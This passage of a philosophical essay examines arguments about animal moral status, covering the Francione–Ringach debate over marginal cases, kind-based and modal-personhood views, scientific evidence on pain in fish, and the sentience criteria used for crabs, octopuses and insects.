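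The philosopher Jeff Sebo objects to how Kagan arrives at his weights. In his review of *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he notes that Kagan tests each theory by asking whether its results seem acceptable in simple cases, such as a choice between a human and a fish. Sebo thinks people's reactions to such cases are unreliable. People notice happiness more easily in humans, and they blame an animal's limits on its nature when its living conditions may be the cause. They also know that they would have to change nearly everything about how they live if animals had a higher status. Kagan could suggest rounding the animals' scores up to correct for this, but Sebo answers that people would rely on the same biased reactions to decide how far to round.

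Sebo believes that without the biases, the gap in status between a human and a fish would close completely. The biases alone don't prove that, but they make it unwise to rest Kagan's view mainly on how things seem. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), another review of the book, rejects Kagan's claims that moral standing is ultimately grounded in agency and that unitarianism demands too much. The second claim is an odd reason for giving mice a lower status, since helping every poor person in the world would also demand a great deal, and nobody infers that the poor count for less.

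One way to check for favouritism is to see whether philosophers accept their own scale when it works against humans. Kagan does, since he allows that beings with much greater abilities than ours would have a higher status than we do. This is to his credit, though it has little practical effect unless we encounter such beings. McMahan applies his discount to human foetuses, which is a more serious test.

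McMahan has a good reason to discount the harm of death when connection is weak, but he says his account doesn't fix the relative weights of lost life and connection. Bowhead whales can live for two hundred years, so by years alone a young whale has more to lose than any human, and the discount reverses this only if it is steep enough. In the table above, doubling the cow's connection from 0.15 to 0.3 halves the number of cows whose deaths would equal the person's, from ten to five. No experiment has shown which figure is right, and most of the people who choose between them eat beef, which gives them an interest in the lower one.

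Francione's suspicion therefore applies to the weights even where there is no threshold to move. His argument about property gives him a practical reason to press it, since owners would do the weighing. Kagan gives animals rights against harm, but the strength of these rights varies with status, so it takes a smaller benefit to override a fish's right than a person's. Francione's right not to be property doesn't vary in this way. Kagan places hens on the second-lowest of his six levels. A hen would have a real right not to be killed under his system, but somebody would still have to decide how much human benefit is enough to override it.

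## The human who fails the same test

Scientists who experiment on mice have to explain why medical research may kill a mouse but not a person, and most of their explanations mention the human mind. The neuroscientist Dario Ringach gave his explanation in 2012 in *The moral relevance of human intelligence*, a post on Speaking of Research, a website that defends animal research. Francione, who had already debated him at Rutgers, replied in the comments.

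Ringach gave two reasons why human intelligence matters morally. The first was that it makes new kinds of suffering possible. A mother dying of cancer suffers from knowing that her children will grow up without her and that she will never see them marry, as well as from physical pain, while a mouse with the same disease has no such fears. The second was that intelligence lets humans fight suffering, through vaccines, diagnostic tests and cures that have helped both people and animals. This was a direct reply to Francione's comparison with flying, since neither birds' flight nor dolphins' sonar helps them combat disease.

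Francione replied with a story about two people. Jill loves art and becomes severely depressed when somebody destroys it, while Jack thinks art is a waste of time and laughs. Jill can suffer in a way that Jack can't, but her life doesn't matter more than his. Francione added that understanding sometimes makes suffering easier to bear. At the dentist he knows why it hurts and that it will stop, whereas a mouse in a laboratory knows neither. As for vaccines, he thought a talent for relieving suffering may give someone a duty to use it, but doesn't make that person more valuable.

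Ringach objected that he wasn't ranking anybody, only asking whether Jack may burn a painting when he knows what that will do to Jill. Jack shouldn't, and Francione has no reason to disagree. But Jill's love of art, though a reason to leave her paintings alone, doesn't justify experimenting on Jack, and Ringach needed that kind of justification for using mice. The point about vaccines doesn't provide it either, since most people never help to develop a vaccine and nobody thinks we may therefore experiment on them.

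Ringach came closer to a justification when he said that basic rights come from humans' ability to live by agreed rules in a community of equals. The New York judges who refused to free Tommy the chimpanzee had a similar idea. This raises the question of whether humans who can't follow any rules have basic rights.

### Francione's question

Francione asked whether Ringach would inflict suffering and death on a seriously mentally disabled human to find a cure. The person would live in "a sort of 'eternal' present" and have no family, but would not be brain-dead. Ringach asked whether he could assume that science would never restore this person's health and that the experiment would cause no suffering in the rest of the population. Francione agreed and added that all the experts considered the condition incurable, the scientists would work in complete secrecy, and the death would directly benefit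 at least one cognitively normal human who could not get that benefit any other way.

Ringach disliked the secrecy and asked whether Francione thought that hiding an experiment made it acceptable. In his own restatement of the case, the patient has roughly the mind of a mouse and no chance of recovery, nobody else would suffer, and the work would reduce suffering. Under those conditions he answered yes, and he said it was morally irrelevant that the cells were human rather than a mouse's. He suspected that such conditions exist only in philosophy textbooks.

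"Well at least you are not being a speciesist," Francione wrote, adding that in thirty years he had hardly ever seen a researcher admit this in public. Francione would kill neither the human nor the mouse, even to cure cancer, a position Ringach thought most people would find objectionable. Francione concluded that Ringach was committed to using a badly impaired human to save a healthy orangutan, and perhaps to sacrificing ordinary people for someone with a mind like Plato's. Ringach thought Francione was imagining a world in which people don't care about each other, and that Francione's theory did not allow for moral dilemmas.

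The answer was less of a slip than it may look, because Ringach had reported in Speaking of Research's *The Human or the Mouse?* (2011) that he told the audience at Rutgers he didn't place all humans above all animals. Francione's inference about the orangutan seems right if nobody else's feelings are involved. His inference about Plato is weaker, because Ringach can say that everyone who can live by shared rules has the same rights, however clever they are.

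In the real world, then, Ringach protects the impaired patient mainly because harming her would distress other people. He accepted that the same reasoning applies to animals, writing that if most of the public felt about laboratory mice as activists do, scientists would probably have to stop using them. But this reasoning seems to misidentify who is wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to Kant, who thought cruelty to a dog is bad because it hardens people towards each other. Someone who whips a severely brain-damaged child wrongs the child, whether or not anyone else is upset.

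### The dilemma

Francione's question relies on the argument from marginal cases, which is much older than his exchange with Ringach. It is aimed at people who deny that they are prejudiced against animals. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, whom Simon Cushing quotes, wrote that people don't treat animals differently because of their fur and feathers, but because animals differ from humans in ways that could matter morally. If those ways are mental abilities, the argument runs:

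1. Suppose that a being has full moral status only if it has enough of some mental ability.
2. If the threshold is low enough for every human to reach, some animals reach it too.
3. If the threshold is high enough to exclude every animal, some humans fall below it.
4. So no threshold gives full moral status to every human and to no animal.

*Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* quotes Singer as writing that a characteristic all humans share must be a "lowest common denominator", and that animals will then share it too.

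If every human and every animal is scored on one scale for a cognitive ability, with *h* the lowest human score and *a* the highest animal score, then a threshold *t* that protects all humans and no animals must satisfy *a* < *t* ≤ *h*. No such threshold exists if even one human scores no higher than one animal. Choosing a different ability helps only if every human scores higher than every animal on that one.

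Like the irrelevance argument, the argument from humans who fail the test works even if nobody has ever raised a threshold. People could also raise thresholds unfairly even if every human could outthink every ape. The two complaints are still connected, because raising *t* to exclude a clever animal also puts more humans below it. Anyone who responds to Kanzi the bonobo by requiring phrases inside phrases has to explain what happens to people who never master them.

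However, the dilemma supports less than Francione needs. It implies only that an animal should have the protection of a human with similar abilities. Every conscious human may have a richer mind than a sardine. If so, the dilemma gives sardines no protection, and Francione has to rely on his argument that abilities beyond sentience are irrelevant. His own criterion also excludes some humans, since anencephalic babies, who are born without most of their brains, presumably feel nothing and so have no rights under it. The real dispute is about humans who are conscious but have few other mental abilities.

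Fewer humans fail the test than Singer's early writing suggested. In *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* (1978), Leslie Pickering Francis and Richard Norman complained that he lumped very different people together as "permanently retarded". Most people with Down's syndrome can talk about the past and the future, and so can form plans that death would interrupt. Francis and Norman knew of no ape that could. A threshold at this level would protect nearly everyone with Down's syndrome. They admitted that it excludes anencephalic babies, but said that people already disagree about what we owe them. Some humans would still fall below the threshold with animals, since some people who are plainly conscious never learn any language.

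### Attempts to block the comparison

Ringach had raised several objections to the argument in April 2012, in Speaking of Research's *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument*. He rejected the assumption that only an individual's own characteristics matter, which philosophers call moral individualism. He pointed out that a rock and a dead cat both lack interests, but few people would let a child kick the cat around for fun. That is true, but the reason is how the people watching would feel, not any claim the cat has on anyone.

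He also thought it impractical to assess everyone individually. A driver who swerves to avoid a squirrel, but not if that would endanger a child, has no time to examine either of them. But scientists choose their animals months ahead and keep records on each one, so a rule that suits drivers isn't obviously right for laboratories. He remarked that impaired patients would make poor experimental subjects because they vary so much. That may be correct, but it explains only why using them would be bad science.

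Ringach's most revealing objection was that philosophers always compare an impaired human with an animal, and never a normal human with an exceptional animal. He found it hard to see how anyone could refuse an ape like the one in Kafka's "A Report to an Academy" if it asked in fluent speech to be treated as a peer. So he would judge the gifted ape by its own abilities but, in most situations, the impaired human by what is normal for humans. His reason was that doctors can seldom be sure that a patient won't recover. That is a good reason for caution with patients, but it doesn't apply in the case Francione described, where Ringach did hold the human to the same standard as the ape.

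### Frey accepts the result

R. G. Frey, who had argued that animals lack beliefs, reached Ringach's conclusion in the 1980s. By then he ranked lives by their quality, but he could find nothing that makes every human life more valuable than every animal life. He concluded that anyone who justifies painful animal experiments by their benefits must accept that the same benefits could justify experiments on some severely impaired humans. Frey took no pleasure in this conclusion, and thought it made the case against animal experiments stronger than most people suppose.

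Frey and Ringach apply a capacity-based criterion without adjusting it to favour humans. The argument from marginal cases can't refute them, because they reject its premise that all conscious humans have full moral status. Most people would give up experiments on mice before they gave up that premise, or at least say they would. Francione can cite that reaction against Frey, but then he can't dismiss people's reactions whenever they favour humans over mice. He needs a reason why using the impaired human is wrong, and his claim that every sentient being has an interest in not being property provides one.

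### Carruthers on rules for everyone

The philosopher Peter Carruthers tries to keep rationality as the source of rights without leaving any human unprotected. In *The Animals Issue* (1992) he treats morality as a set of rules that rational agents would agree on without knowing their position in society. Animals, babies and severely impaired adults can't take part in the agreement, but Carruthers thinks the agents would still give rights to the babies and impaired adults. No sharp line separates a slow adult from a severely impaired one, so trying to draw one would invite abuse. Excluding animals doesn't carry this risk, because the line between humans and animals is easy to see. People also love their children and ageing parents too much to live with rules that left them unprotected.

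Carruthers's argument deals with Francione's secret laboratory better than Ringach's did. Even if nobody finds out, the scientists have broken a rule that everyone has good reason to want. Francione told Ringach that treating a human as though she could reason, when she can't, is "blatant speciesism", and that only Carruthers had offered an argument for it. Francione answers that argument in *Introduction to Animal Rights* (pages 123–125). The charge of speciesism doesn't quite fit, because Carruthers gives the species boundary no importance of its own and uses it only as a safety margin.

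This theory is weak because it bases the impaired person's rights on other people's safety and affection. If people came to love apes or dogs as they love their children, the same reasoning would give apes and dogs rights. If doctors learned to distinguish reliably between mild and severe impairment, one of the reasons for protecting severely impaired people would disappear. The theory still uses rational ability to explain why rights exist, but no longer to determine who has them.

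### Cohen on the kind of being

Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments in a medical journal in 1986, relied on what is normal for a kind. He agreed that people who are senile or brain-damaged may be unable to make moral judgements, and said that they keep their rights because "The issue is one of kind." His argument, as reconstructed by Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, is roughly this:

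1. An individual has rights if it belongs to a kind that has the capacity for free moral judgement, and has none if its kind lacks that capacity.
2. Every human, however impaired, belongs to a kind that has it.
3. Every animal belongs to a kind that lacks it.
4. So all humans have rights, and no animals do.

Nobis replies that everyone belongs to countless kinds. A pig and a philosophy professor, for example, are both sentient beings. If sharing a kind with moral agents is enough to give an impaired human rights, it should be enough for the pig. The professor also belongs to the kind "things on earth", most of which can't make moral judgements, so the same reasoning would mean that the professor has no rights.

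He also doubts that anyone can acquire a status just because other members of their group have it. A student who has failed every exam, for example, doesn't pass the course just because the rest of the class did well.

Neil Levy defended a narrower version in *Cohen and Kinds* (2004). As Nobis reports it, Levy proposes that species is the only kind that matters for rights, so an individual has rights if and only if moral agency is a defining capacity of its species. This blocks the pig example. In *Tom Regan on 'Kind' Arguments Against Animal Rights and For Human Rights*, Nobis (2016) tests the proposal on Regan's case of a few extraterrestrials who can reason morally because of a genetic accident, although the rest of their species can't. Levy's principle implies that these few have no rights, which is very hard to accept.

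Levy could say instead that a being has rights if it either belongs to such a species or has the abilities itself. The extraterrestrials and every impaired human would then have rights. But the argument would no longer show that animals lack rights, because being sentient might also be enough to have them. Nobis doubts that species is enough even for humans, since embryos and permanently unconscious patients are human too. That objection will persuade only readers who already think that embryos have no right to life.

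Cohen's reasoning appeals to people partly because it raises the status of the vulnerable. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) describes a case where the same reasoning would count against someone. Suppose that humans are sinful by nature and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God has made one woman without sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. On Cohen's reasoning, she still deserves hell because it is human nature to be sinful. Most people would expect a just God to judge her as an individual.

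*A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (Fasel, 2025) uses species to include animals, proposing that the law should grant rights according to an animal's species. Earlier that year, in *More Equal Than Others* on the IACL-AIDC Blog, Fasel had denied that this favours the animals most like humans. Octopuses, he wrote, would do well on both of his criteria, because they are sentient with complex interests and because humans have few vested interests in them. Francione would surely object to the second criterion. Hens do badly on it because people profit from them, although Fasel presents this as a question of what is feasible, not of what hens deserve.

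Basing moral status on an individual's kind gives up a capacity-based criterion in the sense that matters for the dilemma. An ability still determines which group is favoured, but the individual's own ability no longer counts. A defender of this view can't still say that a particular ape fails the test because of what it can't do.

### Kagan on what might have been

Shelly Kagan looks for something in the impaired individual that could justify special protection. *What's wrong with speciesism?* (Kagan 2016) argues that most people aren't speciesists. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he gave the example of Superman, who belongs to another species, though nobody thinks he matters less. Kagan argues that people care about persons, meaning beings who are rational and self-aware. He suggests that they also give extra weight to "modal persons",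 who aren't and can't become persons but could have been. A man whose brain was starved of oxygen at birth might have grown up to be a person, but a dog couldn't have, so on this view the man's pain counts for more than the same pain in a dog. Kagan says he isn't confident that the view can be defended.

The idea captures people's sense that the man's condition is a misfortune in a way that the dog's isn't, but regret about what might have been is a poor guide to what someone is due now. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares the man with a kicker in American football who narrowly misses the goal. The fans regret a near miss more than a hopeless one, but the team gets no points for it.

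DeGrazia then imagines two babies who both lack the upper parts of the brain. One lost them through an accident of development in the womb, and the other has genes that could never have produced them. If those genes are essential to who the second baby is, only the first could have been a person, and only the first has the higher status. Yet neither baby will ever be conscious, and their present and future need not differ in any other way.

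In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan adds a problem about potential. Newborn babies aren't modal persons on Kagan's definition, because they can still become persons. It would be odd if a baby gained status by losing that chance. Kagan could also count potential persons, but McMahan points out that a late foetus is closer to being a person than a severely impaired adult is. A late abortion might then be worse than killing the adult, and few people who want to protect impaired adults would welcome that result. Both McMahan and DeGrazia mention gene therapies that might one day turn a dog into a person. Once such a therapy existed, every untreated dog could have been a person.

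Kagan still ties moral status to an ability, but one that the individual doesn't have and never will. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer responds that a version of this view based on what is typical of a species is old in natural law ethics, and that critics have been answering it for years. The Kantian philosopher Allen Wood's view is broader still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he includes beings who have had a rational nature, who potentially have one, or who have part of one, and the last group could easily include chimpanzees.

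### Williams on taking the human side

Ringach quoted the English philosopher Bernard Williams against Francione. Williams thought people should stop looking for an ability that justifies their loyalty to each other. He denied that humans matter more to the universe than other creatures do, and wrote that "the point is about the importance of human beings to human beings". On this view, we don't have to find out what an impaired child can do before treating her as one of us. Francione answered that a racist could say the same about the importance of white people to white people.

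Williams has a better case than that reply allows, since being human shapes nearly everything in a person's life, and race matters largely because people have made it matter. But he needs to show that sharing a species is more like sharing a family than like sharing a race, and McMahan doubts that it is. Parents know and love their children, whereas two humans on different continents may share only their biology, and a severely impaired person can't share our values any more than an animal can. McMahan also notes that loyalty to a group gives reasons only to its members, so moral Martians would have no reason of their own to treat an impaired human better than an animal with similar abilities.

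Even a loyalty that everyone accepts permits little. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's kidneys for her. Francione agrees that anyone would favour their own child in an emergency, but denies that this shows whom we may use. Ringach suggested that Francione might feel differently if he had children, which Francione found insulting. The suggestion doesn't answer his point, because strong feelings for one's own child don't make it acceptable to use other people as resources.

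People who appeal to species loyalty openly abandon any capacity-based criterion. Francis and Norman do something similar when they argue that humans may give more weight to human interests because of their relations with one another. Like Epstein, people who take this position have no cognitive threshold to raise, but they have to explain why favouring humans should extend to eating other animals.

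### Kittay and the objection to the comparison

Some of the strongest criticism of the argument comes from people who share neither Ringach's view of mice nor Francione's use of disabled people as an example. Eva Feder Kittay is an American philosopher whose daughter, Sesha, has severe cognitive disabilities and doesn't speak. Kittay has described Sesha's affection and love of music, and she objects to philosophers who compare people like Sesha with pigs or dogs without knowing anything about them. She argues that philosophers should learn about the people they use as examples and admit how much they don't know.

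Kittay also challenges the facts behind the dilemma. In an unpublished paper that McMahan cites, she speculates that nobody can say with certainty that a particular human has the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that human brains can develop to almost any extent, from anencephaly to normality, so it would be surprising if none fell within the range of animal brains. He is probably right about the range, but Kittay may still be right that an observer can't tell where a particular person falls, especially one who can't talk. Her caution should apply to animals too, since a pig can't talk either and is also easy to underestimate.

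The philosopher Jean Kazez, who defends animals, rejects the argument as both weak and offensive in *Argument from Marginal Cases* (2010). Disabled people have only recently gained a better standing, and most of society still thinks of animals as "just animals", so she expects that equating disabled people with chimpanzees will lower the standing of disabled people sooner than it raises that of chimpanzees, whether or not the comparison is accurate. She also thinks it silly to regard chimpanzees as incomplete humans when they have abilities and a way of life of their own.

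According to Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, the philosopher Oscar Horta thinks it inappropriate to call any human marginal and prefers the term "species overlap". His term removes an insult, but Kittay would object to the comparison under any name. *Marginal Cases on Trial*, an essay that defends the argument, also considers the fear that it could undermine human rights. Ringach's answer suggests that the fear is reasonable. When asked to be consistent, he allowed, if only in theory, that a scientist might use the human, instead of raising the moral status of the mouse.

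Francione doesn't intend that result, and he told Ringach that people have greater obligations to the vulnerable, whether human or not. He could also reach his conclusion from the irrelevance argument alone, without mentioning disabled people. But he would then lose his quickest way of showing that people already accept that argument for humans, and would have to persuade them of it from the beginning.

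## Fish, crabs and insects: whether sentience is also a movable threshold

Critics can apply Francione's argument to his own threshold, sentience. Humans are sentient and value sentience, so he too may have picked a human trait and required other animals to share it. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so scientists have to design tests for sentience, and they can always ask for a harder one. If people who eat pigs can raise the requirement for reason, people who eat fish can do the same with sentience.

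The complaint about tests is the easier one to check, because biologists have argued about pain in fish for more than twenty years.

### Trout with sore lips

An animal can detect damage without feeling anything. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away by reflex, before they feel pain. Biologists call the detection of damage nociception, and the nerve endings that detect it nociceptors.

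Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, found nociceptors, nerve endings that detect harmful stimuli, in rainbow trout. The researchers also injected bee venom or acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, into the lips of some fish. Those trout breathed faster, behaved strangely and took longer to start eating again, and the researchers cautiously suggested that the fish were in discomfort.

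To test whether a painkiller would help fish injected with acid, Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, trained 25 trout to come to a ring for food when a light went on, then divided them into five groups of five. While the fish were under anaesthetic, one group had acid injected into the lips and another had acid and morphine. A third group had salt water, a fourth had morphine alone, and the fifth was handled but not injected.

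The trout given only acid took about 170 minutes to start eating again, compared with about 80 in the other groups. Their gill rate rose from 52 beats a minute to 93, while that of the other fish rose to about 67. The acid-only trout also rocked from side to side on the gravel and rubbed their lips against it. Morphine cut the rubbing from 0.80 times a minute to 0.09, and the rocking from 0.53 to 0.02. Drowsiness probably doesn't explain these drops, since the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they swam, though with five fish in each group only a large difference would have shown up.

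*Science, Sentience, and Animal Welfare* (Jones, 2013) describes another of Sneddon's experiments from the same year. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects, but when the researchers put Lego blocks in the tank, the trout with sore lips stayed close to them. A reflex in the lip wouldn't easily explain this change in behaviour. Sneddon and her colleagues inferred that pain was taking up the fish's attention.

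Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same trout. They pointed out that the injections were huge for such small fish. Each fish in the morphine experiment weighed about 61 grams and received a tenth of a millilitre, which by weight is like injecting 115 millilitres into a 70-kilogram person. The critics also thought that an animal ready to eat within three hours couldn't have been in much pain. The two sides were using the same delay in feeding as evidence for pain and as evidence against it, and nobody had said beforehand how long a trout in pain ought to go without food.

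### Key and the missing cortex

The Australian neuroscientist Brian Key thinks that behaviour is the wrong place to look. Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, starts from the principle that structure determines function. All vertebrates, for instance, smell with similar structures in the forebrain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans feel pain because a region of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has certain kinds of circuits and connections.
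2. Any other vertebrate needs circuits and connections of those kinds to feel pain.
3. Fish don't have them.
4. So fish don't feel pain.

Animal Sentience, which published Key's paper, also printed dozens of replies, most of them hostile. The neuroscientists Antonio and Hanna Damasio questioned the first premise, because the evidence suggests that human feelings don't depend only on the cortex. The second premise drew more criticism. Elwood's *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion* (2016) compared pain with vision. Many animals see well with eyes and nervous systems quite unlike ours, so perhaps they can also feel pain with different anatomy. Jones's *Fish sentience and the precautionary principle* objected that Key begs the question by inferring what every animal needs from what humans need.

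In *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) replies that his critics simplified his view. He says that he never required a human cortex for pain, and that birds appear to have some of the necessary features without one. He argues that anyone who believes a fish feels pain with its brainstem should say which circuits produce it. He doesn't accept clever behaviour as sufficient evidence, because a rodent's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to hold a leg in a position that avoids an electric shock.

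The spinal cord can make an animal withdraw from harm without any feeling of pain, which is a good reason to distrust simple avoidance as evidence of sentience. Key's demand that fish biologists identify the circuits behind pain is less fair, because he can identify the region involved in humans, but nobody can yet explain how activity there produces the feeling of pain.

Whether any of this counts as raising the threshold depends partly on dates. The American neuroscientist James Rose argued in 2002 that pain requires a neocortex. Sneddon and her colleagues had not yet published their work on trout, so he wasn't responding to their results. But Sneddon and Leach (2016), in *Anthropomorphic denial of fish pain*, accuse Key of citing certain studies as proof of pain in mammals while dismissing the same kind of data in fish. If they are right, fish face a stricter test than rats without anyone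 having raised the threshold.

Another sceptic, Derbyshire, came closer to what Francione describes. In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* (2016), he allows that fish might have an immediate, raw kind of "pain", but denies that this is pain in the full sense, which he thinks involves explicitly knowing that one is in pain. He didn't invent this standard for fish, though it sounds like a new demand, because he had used much the same one in 2006 to deny that human foetuses feel pain. But if a raw experience is unpleasant for the fish, it is hard to see why the fish must also know that it is having the experience for it to matter morally.

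Some of the commentators suspected that motives had influenced scientists' conclusions. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, wondered how scientists could reach such different conclusions from essentially the same data, and guessed that some held strong beliefs beforehand. Brown (2016), in *Fish pain*, pointed to the billions of fish that people kill every year and the cost of changing how fisheries do it. That cost is a reason to examine the sceptics' arguments closely, but it doesn't refute them. Key said, correctly, that the number of his critics didn't refute him either. The argument was still going in July 2025, when *Fish feel pain*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied to another claim that consciousness needs a cortex.

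### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

The search for human-like brain structures is even less use with crabs and octopuses, whose ancestors parted from ours more than 500 million years ago. When the British government wanted to know whether to protect them, it commissioned a review through the London School of Economics. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, went through more than 300 studies of cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). They asked eight things about each group of animals:

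1. Does it have nociceptors?
2. Does its brain have regions that combine information from different senses?
3. Do nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions?
4. Do painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change how it responds to harm, as they would if they eased pain?
5. Does it weigh harm against reward, and not just react to each?
6. Does it guard, rub or tend the particular place where it is hurt?
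7. Can it learn to connect harm with something harmless, or learn new ways of avoiding harm?
8. When injured, does it seek out a painkiller?

No single criterion settles whether an animal is sentient. An octopus's severed arm still pulls away from a pinch, so nociceptors alone are very weak evidence. Seeking a painkiller is much better evidence, and octopuses do something like it. In an experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acid came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic.

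Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from very high to none, and counted the criteria rated high or very high. Seven or eight such criteria counted as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong", three or four as "substantial", and two as "some". With one or none, sentience was considered unlikely if researchers had looked for the criteria and unknown if they had not.

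| Group | Criteria met with high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid; cuttlefish | 4 each | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses; penaeid shrimps | 1 each | Unknown |

Low scores came from a lack of research. Birch and colleagues weren't confident that any group failed any of the criteria. Researchers had hardly studied penaeid shrimps, for example, though people farm them commercially. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, a later update, raised squid from four criteria to five.

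The eight criteria revised seven that a British working party had published in 1991, making some requirements easier to meet and others harder. The old list included receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine. Birch and colleagues dropped this requirement because an invertebrate might control pain with some other chemical. They tightened the criteria for behaviour, which an animal could previously meet by reflex or by becoming more sensitive after an injury. Even sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, become more sensitive in this way.

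There is a good reason to ignore reflexes, since people pull their hands off a hot stove before they feel anything. The reason for ruling out whatever anemones can do is harder to defend. Birch and colleagues checked their list against animals at both extremes. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while anemones and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. This is a sensible way to calibrate a test, but nobody knows independently that an anemone feels nothing. Birch and colleagues also say that criteria an anemone could meet wouldn't win wide scientific support. So what people are prepared to believe influenced the test, although it excluded anemones and admitted crabs, which people eat.

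Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including those with low scores. They pointed out that the law already covers every vertebrate, although much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats. In November 2021 the government announced that it would extend protection to both groups, according to LSE's *The science of feeling*. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers non-human vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods, and set up a committee to report on whether ministers pay proper regard to animals' welfare when they make policy.

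This is the opposite of raising a threshold, because the animals met a published standard, or had close relatives that did, and the government accepted the result. But although lobsters gained moral consideration, they are still killed for food, and the Act doesn't forbid boiling them alive. Birch and colleagues wanted a ban on live boiling wherever a more humane method was available, and they advised on better ways to kill lobsters. In its animal welfare strategy for England, published in December 2025, the government said that live boiling was not an acceptable method and promised guidance.

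Francione could take this as confirmation that recognition changes little as long as animals are property. But it is also a problem for him, because the animals passed the test he says should decide the matter. If campaigners waste their time proving that apes are clever, someone might say they also waste it proving that crabs are sentient. He would have to answer that the government applied the right criterion but drew too small a conclusion from it.

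### Insects and the burden of doubt

For a long time most entomologists thought insects feel no pain. Jones cites a 1984 review by Eisemann and colleagues that found no good evidence that they do. Insects will walk on a crushed leg without limping, and some keep eating while another insect eats them. Later researchers found nociception in fruit flies, which by itself shows only that flies detect damage.

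Bumblebees have since done better on the criterion about weighing harm against reward. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let them choose between feeders, some of which stood on pads heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all the feeders held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more when the cool feeders held weaker sugar water. They recognised the feeders by colour, so they must have been relying on memory as well as on the heat they felt. A reflex would pull a bee away from heat however sweet the sugar was. Still, a simple mechanism might weigh reward against harm without any feeling, and an insect that protects itself in one situation may ignore an injury in another.

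SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024) summarises a book by Jonathan Birch, who led the London review. Birch counts insects, octopuses and crabs as "sentience candidates", animals whose sentience is a realistic enough possibility to warrant precautions. He thinks snails and slugs need more research first. He couldn't decide about spiders because there was so little data, and he rules out plants and single-celled organisms. He wants the precautions to be proportionate, so a small chance of sentience may justify an easy change in how people treat an animal but not a very burdensome one.

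Francione wrote in 2012 that he didn't know whether insects or clams are sentient, but that he gave them the benefit of the doubt by watching where he walked and not eating clams. He thought the uncertainty made no practical difference, because the animals that people routinely exploit, including fish and lobsters, are sentient "beyond any doubt". He was too confident about lobsters, which met three of the eight criteria when assessed nine years later. His claim also leaves out bees and silkworms, which people exploit in enormous numbers.

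Uncertainty about sentience is a harder problem for Francione than for Birch, because a right not to be property is all or nothing. A beekeeper either owns the hive or doesn't. Francione therefore needs a threshold for how likely sentience must be before the right applies, just as Steven Wise needed a cut-off for autonomy, but Francione doesn't give one. Erring on the side of sentience is a decent rule for a person deciding what to eat, but as a rule for everyone it needs a limit, or it will eventually cover anemones. This threshold is movable too, but it concerns how much evidence people should require rather than what an animal must be able to do.

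### Feeling and wanting

So far, sentience has meant the capacity to have feelings, as Birch and colleagues define it. Francione's definition, as Dario Ringach remarked, also includes preferences and desires. If wanting is a mental ability beyond feeling, Francione's claim that sentience alone matters contains a hidden second requirement, and he has a capacity-based criterion of his own.

Pain has a sensory side, such as the perception that something is wrong with one's foot, and an unpleasant side, which normally includes wanting it to stop. The two usually go together, but Jones mentions a rare condition called pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but it doesn't bother them. An animal whose every sensation was like that would feel things without caring about any of them, so it would count as sentient under some definitions but not under Francione's.

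Ringach was right about the definition, but Francione can defend the extra requirement Ringach noticed. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but liked and disliked nothing would have nothing to gain or lose, and Francione cares about sentience because it means that things matter to somebody. Nociceptors are therefore weak evidence for his purposes. He needs signs that an animal prefers one outcome to another, such as tolerating heat to get sugar or seeking out an anaesthetic. The 2021 review found little or no evidence of either behaviour in lobsters.

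### Whether having interests is enough

In *Only Sentience Matters*, on The Abolitionist Approach, Francione responds to the objection that sentience is just another favoured trait. He asks whether his view sets up a new hierarchy, with sentient beings above everything else, and says it doesn't, because a being without sentience has no interests. Unlike a rock, a person who can't do algebra can still be badly treated.

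Sentience differs from flight, language or recognising oneself in a mirror, which even the cleaner wrasse may be able to do. A hen that lacks any of those abilities still has a stake in what happens to her, because she is sentient. Someone could object that trees have interests too, since water is good for a tree. Francione would reply that the tree doesn't mind going without it. That seems right if morality is about how things go for somebody, though people who think a forest matters for its own sake will disagree.

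But the answer shows only that sentience is necessary. To get from there to the right not to be property, Francione needs more steps:

1. Every sentient being has interests.
2. A being with interests counts morally for its own sake.
3. So every sentient being counts morally for its own sake.
4. A being that counts in this way has a right not to be used merely as a resource.

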